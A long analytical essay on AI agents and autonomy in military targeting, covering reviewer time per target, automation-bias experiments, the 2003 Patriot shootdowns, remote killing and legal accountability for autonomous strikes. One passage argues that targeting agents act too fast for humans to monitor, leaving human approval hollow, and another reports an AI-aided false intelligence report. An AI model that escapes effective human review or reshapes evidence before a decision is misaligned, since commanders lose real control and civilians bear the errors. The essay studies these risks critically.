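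Suppose a satellite image shows what may be a missile launcher. An AI agent could search recent radio intercepts for related messages, send a drone to take a closer look and check the no-strike list. It could then find an aircraft with enough fuel and a suitable bomb, and give the commander three plans, each with a weapon, a route and a time. The agent would itself make most of the dozens of small decisions that staff used to make, including whether the intercepts were relevant and whether one more look was enough.

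People who follow the technology disagree about whether agents are ready for this. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so it must fail at sufficiently complex tasks. This is a weak objection to agents, which can take many steps and pass hard calculations to ordinary software. A Pentagon intelligence security official said that many offices are building their own agents and that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

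Supporters expect better plans as well as faster ones. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that planning agents could reduce groupthink and the habit of telling superiors what they want to hear. Clark fears that plans will get worse. In an ordinary planning team, people with different expertise check each other's work, and he thinks this protection disappears when one program produces the plan and nobody can see how. An agent that challenged a human team's plan would keep both advantages, but it would save far less time than one that replaced the team.

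### Is approval still a decision?

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that software agents can make human judgement ineffective even when a person approves every strike. The argument starts from a modest requirement that human judgement be one of the main factors explaining why an army hit one target and not another. Much of that explanation usually lies in the intelligence and in which reports the staff trusted, combined or ignored.

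An agent that does this work takes over initiative and interpretation from people. It decides what to look for next and when to consult a person, and it decides what an order or an ambiguous report means. Davidovic gives the example of a drone that detects four vehicles, a patrol that reports a "small convoy", and an intercepted request for fuel for a different number of trucks. An agent might treat the mismatch as a clue rather than an error, and it would have settled what the evidence means before a commander saw the result.

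Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a solid alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the innocent suspect ends up in court mainly because of the officer's choice of evidence.

Davidovic also considers the objection that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design, test and instruct the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent breaks a goal into smaller goals and keeps revising them as its memory grows, so the outcome may be far from anything its designers or commanders intended. Having someone watch the agent would not help much either, because it works too fast for a person to follow without another AI system to interpret its actions.

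The argument is more convincing about analysts than about commanders. Commanders have always relied on other people to choose which intelligence they see, and an AI agent mainly replaces the analyst's judgement. This is a loss, because a commander can ask an analyst why she ignored a report, and a second analyst may disagree with her. But the commander's decision can still matter if he or she can demand all the intelligence, which may include evidence against the strike that was left out.

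Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents, and thinks a ban on them is unrealistic. Davidovic instead recommends better testing, some fixed rules that the language model cannot reinterpret, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the result, and warns that without these measures a final human signature is little more than "window-dressing".

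### How much time does a reviewer have?

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which sounds too fast for careful thought. But several people can review different targets at once. If n reviewers are on duty at any moment and the army reviews T targets a day, then:

minutes per target = 1,440n / T

Ten reviewers sharing 1,000 targets would have about 14 minutes for each. The table repeats this calculation for other rates. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack.

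| Rate | One target every | Time each, with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 a day | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | About 4 |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | About 10 |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | About 52 |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds | 250 |

Fourteen minutes per target may be an overestimate. If the ten people include analysts, lawyers and commanders, and one of each must examine every target, each person has less than five minutes per target. If a single commander must approve every target, that commander has 86 seconds for each, however many people help. Targets also tend to arrive in bursts, which leaves less time for each one during busy periods.

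The figure could also be far too low. The United States could have prepared many of its first-day targets in Iran weeks or months earlier, so the pace of the strikes doesn't show how quickly people reviewed them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that misunderstandings about AI in those strikes obscure the deeper question of how much deliberation armies are giving up for speed. The Israeli officer's 20 seconds is stronger evidence of a hasty review than any average, because it describes what someone did.

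Even a long review can be worthless. A reviewer could study an old satellite image for 14 minutes without learning that the building is now a school, while another might need only a few seconds to see that a "missile launcher" is a cement mixer. Whether a review is real depends more on what the reviewer can see and do:

- **Access to evidence.** The reviewer should be able to open the original image, see its date and read reports that contradict the software. A confidence score is no substitute, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence.
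- **Authority to refuse.** A rejection has to stop the strike, and the reviewer should not suffer for it. Someone who must justify every refusal but no approvals will soon learn to approve.
- **Alternatives from outside the software.** If the screen offers three ways to attack, a conscientious officer may compare them carefully and never consider waiting a day. A colleague who has not seen the software's options may be more likely to suggest it.

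Faster targeting can weaken these safeguards even if no one removes them. Manson told GZERO Media that staff are losing the ability to cross-check targets as the process speeds up. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect some officers to stop double-checking because they assume the software has already done it. Experiments on automation bias have tested how readily people defer to machines.

### Can people make the judgement before launch?

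Some defenders of highly automated targeting argue that people don't have to judge each attack at the last moment. Commanders already decide much in advance through target lists, no-strike lists, limits on expected civilian deaths, and rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force. A decision that specialists debated for a week may well be better than one a tired officer made in a minute.

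*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes fairly simple machines and constant supervision. It proposes that as machines become more capable, people should command them much as they command subordinates under mission command, while remaining responsible for the outcome. In mission command, a tradition with roots in the Prussian army, a commander sets out the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risks they will accept, and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

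Mission command works with people because they understand more than their orders say. A lieutenant who finds families sheltering in a weapons store knows that the commander would want to hear about it, even if no order mentioned families. Software may not make that connection. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command, because the answer depends on the context.

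The difference matters most when something changes after launch. Suppose a commander approves a missile strike on a weapons store. The intelligence is recent, no civilian deaths are expected, and the flight will take 90 minutes. Forty minutes after launch, 60 people fleeing the fighting take shelter next door.

If the missile can't receive messages, only a limit set before launch could have saved the families, such as a ban on using slow missiles near housing. If the missile has a data link, as newer Tomahawks do, someone can divert it. That person has 50 minutes to learn about the families, find an officer with the authority to cancel, and send the order. An autonomous drone could instead follow a rule to abort if it detects civilians within 100 metres. The rule would probably work if the families were standing in the street, but not if they were already indoors.

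Before launch, planners can therefore allow only for changes that they foresee and the weapon can detect. Handling any other change requires a person with current information and a way to stop the attack.

Decision support could help here, because faster planning leaves less time for the facts to change. Suppose that in any hour, one target in 1,000 changes in a way that makes attacking it unacceptable. If staff last checked 1,000 targets 72 hours before impact, about 70 would have changed by then, compared with about two if they checked two hours before. Software could also watch all 1,000 sites for new arrivals, which would otherwise take a huge staff. The benefit disappears if the army uses the time it saves to attack more targets instead of rechecking them.

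A late check appears to have prevented a serious mistake in the spring of 2026. CNN reported in September that US special operations staff had used AI to help write an intelligence report that wrongly said a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Planes were already in the air for an operation to intercept the ship when further investigation found the error. Rules written beforehand might not have prevented the mistake, because the false report made the ship look like the kind of vessel the operation was meant to stop.

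## How well do people judge when they supervise machines or kill from afar?

People who check a machine's advice sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one. In the first experiment to test this on future army officers, they switched to the wrong answer in about 8 per cent of the cases in which the machine was wrong, compared with 18 per cent among other young people. Laboratory studies also suggest that people are more willing to harm someone who is not in the same room, but nobody has shown that soldiers far from a target make worse decisions than soldiers close to it.

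The closest evidence on autonomous weapons comes from the Patriot air defence system, which can fire by itself while a crew supervises. The experiments on advice and the studies of drone crews are less direct, because they concern decision support and remotely piloted aircraft.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

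Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

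People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With an AI adviser, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch when the pictures were harder, and less than two points more likely when the AI was described as well tested.

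Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the curve shows who relies on AI, including people who rightly switch from a wrong answer to a correct one, so it can't show who relies on it too much. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing.

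In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
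| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Score for AI knowledge and experience, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The cadets also sensibly switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, while the comparison group switched about equally often in both cases.

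Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training explains the gap between the cadets and the comparison group. The cadets took part in 2025, and the comparison group in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, and people who can tell the aircraft apart need less help. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for skill, though the five practice rounds used to measure skill are a rough guide. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

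#### How often do people reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 45.1 per cent of rounds for the comparison group and 44.4 per cent for the cadets, and conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures seem too high because they count every round in which the AI was right and the person did not switch, apparently including those in which the person's first answer was already right. Four of the nine versions of a round had an AI adviser, so 702 people with five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 AI rounds. The analysis contains 1,592, so it cannot have been limited to rounds in which the person and the AI disagreed. A better measure would count only rounds in which the person was wrong and the AI was right.

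The opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct output, can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

#### Why real reviewers may do worse

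In both experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An analyst can't do this when software has already drawn a box around a "missile launcher", so the results may understate how much people defer to targeting software. The experiments also could not test what happens when software fails to flag something and nobody looks for it.

Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software is wrong about one target in ten and reviewers catch 80 per cent of its errors. They will miss two errors in every 100 targets. If better software is wrong about only one target in 50, but reviewers trust it more and catch just 20 per cent of its errors, they will still miss 1.6 in every 100 targets. The number of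 wrong attacks would fall by only a fifth, even though the software makes 80 per cent fewer errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews fired at two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Crews used this mode against ballistic missiles because they arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step.

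Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine of them successful shots at Iraqi missiles. The other two hit a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. With only two mistakes in that many flights, a crew could have watched the system for weeks without seeing one. But both mistakes were among just 11 engagements, an error rate of 18 per cent. Crews therefore learned little from everyday experience about how far to trust the system when it was about to fire.

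The Tornado case fits automation bias fairly well. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Hawley found that Patriot units had learned a culture of "trusting the system without question", and they trained through routine drills. Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this.

A more sceptical crew would still have struggled, because it would have had little to check the screen against. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars.

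The loss of the F/A-18 was a different kind of failure. After the first accident, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18. The officer had either not known or forgotten which mode the batteries were in, and more doubt about the machine's advice would not have corrected that.

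Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in this explanation, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and excessive trust. Hawley did not want to abolish automatic mode. A crew that checked every shot during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed, and the people it was protecting might die.

### Does distance make harm easier?

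In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was acting. Milgram ran four versions with 40 male volunteers each, moving the volunteer closer to the victim each time.

| Where the victim was | Volunteers who gave the strongest shock |
|---|---|
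| In another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In another room, with his voice audible | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| In the same room, with the volunteer pressing his hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

In Milgram's experiments, volunteers obeyed much less often when they shared a room with the victim, but hearing him complain from another room made almost no difference. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers obeyed to the end. A drone crew is far from the people it may kill and in constant contact with its commanders. Milgram got the most obedience from that combination, although commanders can also order a crew to hold fire.

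Unlike Milgram's volunteers, soldiers have training and rules, as well as comrades to protect. They usually expect to attack armed enemies rather than an innocent man. Some of the volunteers also suspected that the shocks were fake.

The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues used ladybirds to isolate the effect of distance on killing, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. They gave 317 students ten ladybirds each and a machine that appeared to grind them up, and asked them to kill at least two. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others watched and listened over a video link, and half of these believed the machine was on the other side of the country.

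Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than those operating it remotely. Those who thought the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was in the same building. If people react similarly in war, moving a drone pilot from 10 kilometres away to 10,000 may matter less than taking the pilot off the battlefield in the first place. The result also suggests that a live video feed does not fully restore the reluctance to kill that people feel when they are present.

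Experiments on insects are weak evidence about killing people. Both experiments also measured willingness to do harm, not the ability to choose the right target. A soldier who is reluctant to kill may spare civilians, but also a gunman who is about to attack them.

### What remote crews see

Drone crews can know the people they kill rather well. Seth Norrholm, a psychiatry professor who has reviewed the research, told Army Times that crews track targets for "weeks, months and sometimes years" (*DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots*, 2026). They may learn when a man leaves for work and which children are his, and they often keep watching after a strike.

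In *Distant Intimacy*, Williams points out that this closeness goes only one way. The crew sees the target's face and watches the target die, while the target cannot see the crew, threaten it or surrender to it.

Close observation can also mislead. A camera shows what people do, but the crew has to guess why. In August 2021 American drone crews followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before a strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The US Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias had contributed. The people watching expected a bomb, so they mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack, and watching for longer gave them more to misread.

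#### Distress among drone crews

Some drone operators report symptoms of trauma, which suggests that killing by video does not feel like a game to them. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3 per cent met the symptom criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with usual estimates of 10 to 18 per cent for troops returning from deployment. Fewer than 1 per cent of drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their medical records, so many cases may go unrecorded. But only 49 per cent of operators answered the survey, and they may have been in better or worse mental health than the rest.

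Some of the strain comes from working conditions. Symptoms were more common among operators who worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent over two years at the same station. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle and McDonald, 2014), which reports a separate survey, found that operators complained mainly of low staffing, extra duties, shift work and long hours. About 11 per cent reported high distress, but fewer than 2 per cent reported severe PTSD symptoms.

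Post-traumatic stress among crews is also linked to the harm they see, whether they helped to cause it or could not prevent it. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covered 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time, and 6.15 per cent of them met the symptom criteria for the disorder. The risk was higher for those who had more often watched enemy forces kill bystanders or felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death.

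Other studies of drone crews' mental health have mixed results. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that average depression and anxiety scores among 41 Israeli drone operators were below the diagnostic cut-offs. Army Times cites a 2023 review that found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in the crews of piloted aircraft, but Williams describes the two groups as comparable. The results depend partly on whether researchers compare drone crews with pilots or infantry, and on whether they count symptoms or diagnoses.

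Congress has ordered the Pentagon to conduct a study that, according to DefenseScoop (2025), would cover burnout and moral injury. Moral injury is the lasting distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's values, and a standard PTSD questionnaire may miss it.

These studies are good evidence that remote killing affects some of the people who do it. They are much weaker evidence about how well crews judge, because an operator may choose targets carefully or carelessly whether or not he or she is distressed.

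### What disappears when nobody is watching

An autonomous weapon can spare its operators from seeing anyone die. It also removes the person who might notice something nobody planned for, such as a man carrying a child out of a target building.

Without a crew watching the aftermath, the army may also lose a witness. A crew can report that it killed the wrong people, and its distress may make the mistake harder for commanders to ignore. An army could reduce this loss by recording what the weapon sees and sending another drone to look afterwards, but people would have to watch the recordings.

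How much human judgement is lost depends on the weapon that autonomy replaces. Artillery crews and cruise missile planners often never see the people they kill, so an autonomous drone that can recognise a bus and abort might be safer for civilians than a shell. But replacing a remotely piloted drone whose crew has a clear view removes human observation from the attack.

### The case for distance and machines

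Soldiers at close range do not always judge well. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may also shoot at a car because waiting another five seconds could be fatal.

A drone crew can wait to strike because nobody is shooting at it. Williams describes the calm, shared decision at the centre of most arguments for drones. The crew sends live video to colleagues and commanders, who check it against other intelligence, and chooses to strike when few civilians are nearby. He calls this account "idealized" but accepts, for the sake of argument, another scholar's estimate that drones distinguish between fighters and civilians better than the plausible alternatives. He warns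 that the data needed for a confident comparison are unavailable, partly because the United States has not published its own.

Distance removes the fear of being shot more reliably than it removes fatigue or anger. Some American drone crews work 12-hour shifts, and many change shifts every month or two. Chappelle and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of 296 operators, in which between 14 and 26 per cent reported high levels of exhaustion. Remote crews can also watch friendly troops die. The Kabul strike came three days after a bomb at the city's airport killed 13 American service members, and the people who ordered the strike feared another attack.

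The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no anger or fear and, with no need to survive, could hold fire until they are certain. This is a serious argument against assuming that a human decision is always safer. But the people who set a robot's limits still have emotions, and a vengeful commander could give it a wide search area and a loose definition of the enemy. Robots can also misidentify targets, as the Patriot air defence system did when it mistook a fighter jet for a missile.

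#### How to test it

A useful test would separate readiness to attack from the ability to tell armed groups from civilians. Suppose soldiers on the ground encounter 100 armed groups and 100 groups of civilians. They attack 60 of the armed groups and, by mistake, 10 of the civilian ones. A remote crew that attacks 80 armed groups and 20 civilian ones is more willing to shoot than the soldiers but not clearly better at telling the groups apart. A crew that attacks 80 armed groups and only 5 civilian ones has better judgement. Both remote crews would score equally well if the test counted only enemies killed.

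Researchers could test experienced soldiers on realistic scenes in which the right answer is known. Each soldier would be randomly assigned to decide in person, over video, with an AI adviser or as the supervisor of a machine that acts on its own. Some should be tired or under time pressure. Researchers should also test the machine alone on the same scenes. Many of the scenes should be ordinary ones in which nothing should be attacked, because soldiers who saw a target every minute would realize they were being tested and stay alert.

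Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the fear of death or the wish to avenge a friend, so armies would also have to open their records to investigators. Investigators could use recordings and site visits to compare attacks made under similar rules and in similar places. They would need records of cases in which crews held fire as well, because casualty counts don't include attacks that someone rightly called off.

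### Training and screens

After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before firing, and taught operators how to question the system's classifications, with practice based on the two accidents. No controlled study seems to have measured whether these changes reduced errors. Hawley wrote that similar mistakes were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006. By 2017, he still saw them in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

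Hawley thinks operators need longer training with difficult and surprising cases, and more years in the job before the Army moves them elsewhere. The cadet experiment is consistent with this, since the better-prepared group made fewer mistakes. However, it did not test a training course. A proper trial would train some crews the new way and others the old way, then give both groups the same unfamiliar problems.

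The evidence for redesigning the screen is somewhat better, though it comes mostly from outside the armed forces. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a recommendation and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so adding a paragraph of reasons beside each target may do harm.

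Making people decide before they see the machine's answer can encourage them to check it. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meal ingredients, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. A targeting cell could ask an analyst to label an image before the software's label appears, at least for a random sample of targets. However, participants in the experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, and an army that bought its software to save time may dislike such designs even more.

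## Who is responsible when a distant autonomous strike goes wrong?

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the state that used it is the easiest to hold responsible. Courts can also convict a person who launched it knowing that it would hit civilians, and some may convict a person who knew only that it might. If everyone took proper care and the software still failed, nobody will probably be punished under existing law. A soldier's honest mistake isn't punished either, so much of the dispute is about whether autonomous weapons will lead to more deaths that nobody is punished for.

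### The duties of an attacker

A 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions contains the main rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. A similar presumption protects things that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. Someone planning a long-range attack therefore has to consider both whether a building was a barracks when the satellite photographed it and whether it will still be one when the missile arrives.

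Proportionality allows an attack that will kill civilians, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other. The test is what the planner could reasonably expect at the time, not how many people died. For a weapon that searches for two hours, the planner has to estimate who might come near any possible target during that time.

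The duty of precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. An army with a surveillance drone overhead must check more than an army without one, because more checking is feasible.

The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, explains that forces must take account of changes on the ground rather than rely only on earlier estimates.

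Read narrowly, the duty to cancel an attack would disappear once an army lost contact with its weapon, because no reason to cancel would become apparent. That would reward armies for not looking. A more sensible reading combines this duty with the duty to choose suitable weapons. If planners know that jamming will cut the link and that civilians may arrive, they should shorten the search, shrink the area or use a different weapon.

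Software can help, for example by aborting a strike when it detects a crowd, but the legal duties stay with people. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* stresses that the humans using a weapon must comply with the law, however sophisticated the weapon is.

### A bus enters the search area

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search 20 square kilometres of farmland for armoured troop carriers. Drone surveillance all morning has shown no civilian traffic there. The weapon has passed its tests and will search for no more than two hours. Jammers cut its radio link soon after launch. An hour later, a bus driver avoiding a shelled road turns into the area. The software classifies the bus as a troop carrier, and the weapon strikes it, killing 12 passengers.

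#### The operator and the commander

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but the operator meant to attack troop carriers. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a conviction generally requires intent and knowledge. Heller notes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that customary law sometimes also accepts recklessness, which means knowing of a risk and going ahead anyway. The operator in this example was not reckless either. If the link had worked and the operator had watched the bus approach without calling off the attack, there would be grounds to prosecute.

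The commander who ordered the launch may be hard to hold responsible too. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists four obstacles to treating the weapon as a subordinate. A machine has no intentions, so it can't commit a crime. The commander may not know what it is about to do. Nobody can punish it, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it. For the same reasons, the commander may lack the "effective control" that the doctrine requires.

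Heller, a law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, agrees that command responsibility does not cover machines, but it does cover the people who operate them. If one of those people committed a crime, prosecutors might not need to know which one. In Naser Orić's case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. But nobody in the bus example committed a crime, so the commander has no crime to answer for.

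The commander's responsibility would change if a second bus were struck a week later, because the commander would by then know about the problem. Human Rights Watch asks whether one machine's mistake would put a commander on notice about every machine of that model. It usually should, because machines running identical software tend to have the same faults, while soldiers do not. If the army replied that an update had fixed the fault, investigators would need to ask who had tested the update.

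#### The programmer and the manufacturer

Suppose an engineer knew from tests that the software mistook one bus in 50 for a troop carrier. If the engineer told the army, the people who chose to use the weapon anyway bear more responsibility. If the engineer hid the result, the engineer may be the most to blame.

In a similar example from Heller, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who launched it is innocent, but the programmer knew of the fault and could be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime. But aiding a crime normally requires someone else to have committed it, and here the officer did not. Prosecutors might argue instead that the programmer used the officer as an unwitting instrument, but they would have to prove much more than carelessness.

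Suing the manufacturer would be hard, at least in the United States. Human Rights Watch explains that military contractors are generally immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. That protection may not apply if the military bought a standard product. Human Rights Watch expected armed forces to be closely involved in designing autonomous weapons, but companies such as Anduril and Helsing now develop some weapons before any army orders them, which could weaken their claim to immunity.

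American contractors would still have a second immunity, which covers claims arising from combat. It protected the maker of the air defence weapon that the USS Vincennes fired at an Iranian airliner in 1988. Even without any immunity, the passengers' families would have had to prove that the weapon was defective. The deaths alone would not have proved this, since the law permits some civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed.

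Criminal law may offer another way to assign responsibility. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) considers whether suppliers of AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute. The International Criminal Court tries people rather than companies, so the defendants would be executives or engineers.

#### The state

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the 1977 treaty requires it to pay compensation for violations when the case demands it. The families would not have to prove that any particular person meant harm. Human Rights Watch accepts that state responsibility would be relatively easy to assign.

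A state owes the victims' families compensation only if it broke the law, and on one view an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the rule of distinction. Even if the state did break the law, the families may have nowhere to sue. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, American courts dismissed claims against the government because the ship had been in combat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

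A state could promise in advance to compensate anyone its autonomous weapons wrongly harm, whoever was at fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree, and objects that compensation is not accountability because it condemns nobody and does little to deter the next mistake. Those limits are real, but the bus passengers' families would still be better off with such a scheme.

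### How large is the accountability gap?

Human Rights Watch concludes that nobody would be adequately accountable. Punishment is supposed to deter future crimes and show victims that someone wronged them, but a machine cannot feel punishment and the people around it will usually lack criminal intent. Immunity also blocks most lawsuits. The organisation therefore wants these weapons banned.

Heller replies that the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. A soldier who fires a rocket at an ammunition depot is not a war criminal if dozens of civilians arrive while it is in flight. Neither is a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The bus example differs mainly in that software made the mistake.

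Whether this settles the matter depends on how often the mistakes happen. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians, 30 deliberately and 70 by honest mistake, while autonomous weapons doing the same work wrongly kill 80, all by mistake. The weapons save 20 lives, but the number of deaths for which no court can convict anyone rises from 70 to 80, so the gap grows by Heller's test. Human Rights Watch is right that this would matter to the families, but preferring 100 deaths to 80 for the sake of some convictions would be odd.

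#### Reckless launches

Defenders of existing law would argue that the decision to launch can itself be the crime. The treaty prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Launching an indiscriminate attack while knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm is a war crime. On this argument, a commander who sends a weapon over a busy road when it can't recognise buses may be guilty without knowing which bus it will hit.

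Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, doubts that this would work in practice. International criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills in an unforeseeable way while nobody is watching. Once jamming has cut the link to the weapon, only decisions made before launch can count.

Those decisions may be enough to establish responsibility if the risk was high. If a weapon misidentifies one bus in 50 and 25 buses are expected in the area, the chance that it will misidentify at least one is about 40 per cent. A commander who knew that and launched anyway could hardly claim that the error was unforeseeable.

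Existing law is less suited to small risks that add up. If only one bus is likely to pass during each search, the risk per launch is 2 per cent, which a commander might reasonably accept for an important target. Over 200 launches, the commander should expect to hit about four buses. The law mostly assesses attacks one at a time, so every launch could be lawful even though the total harm was predictable. Artillery creates the same problem, but an autonomous weapon's error rate is easier to measure beforehand, so ignoring the total is harder to excuse.

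### Finding out what happened

Soldiers can sometimes walk over after a firefight and see whom they shot, but after a long-range strike the attacker usually has no troops at the site. The first people there may be rescuers, who have to move wreckage to reach survivors, or enemy officials with an interest in what outsiders conclude. This leaves the side that was struck with the wreckage, the bodies and the witnesses, while the attacker has the orders, the weapon's settings and any video the weapon sent back.

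Wreckage can provide evidence about a strike, as it did after a drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer with its object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that people had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that it had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

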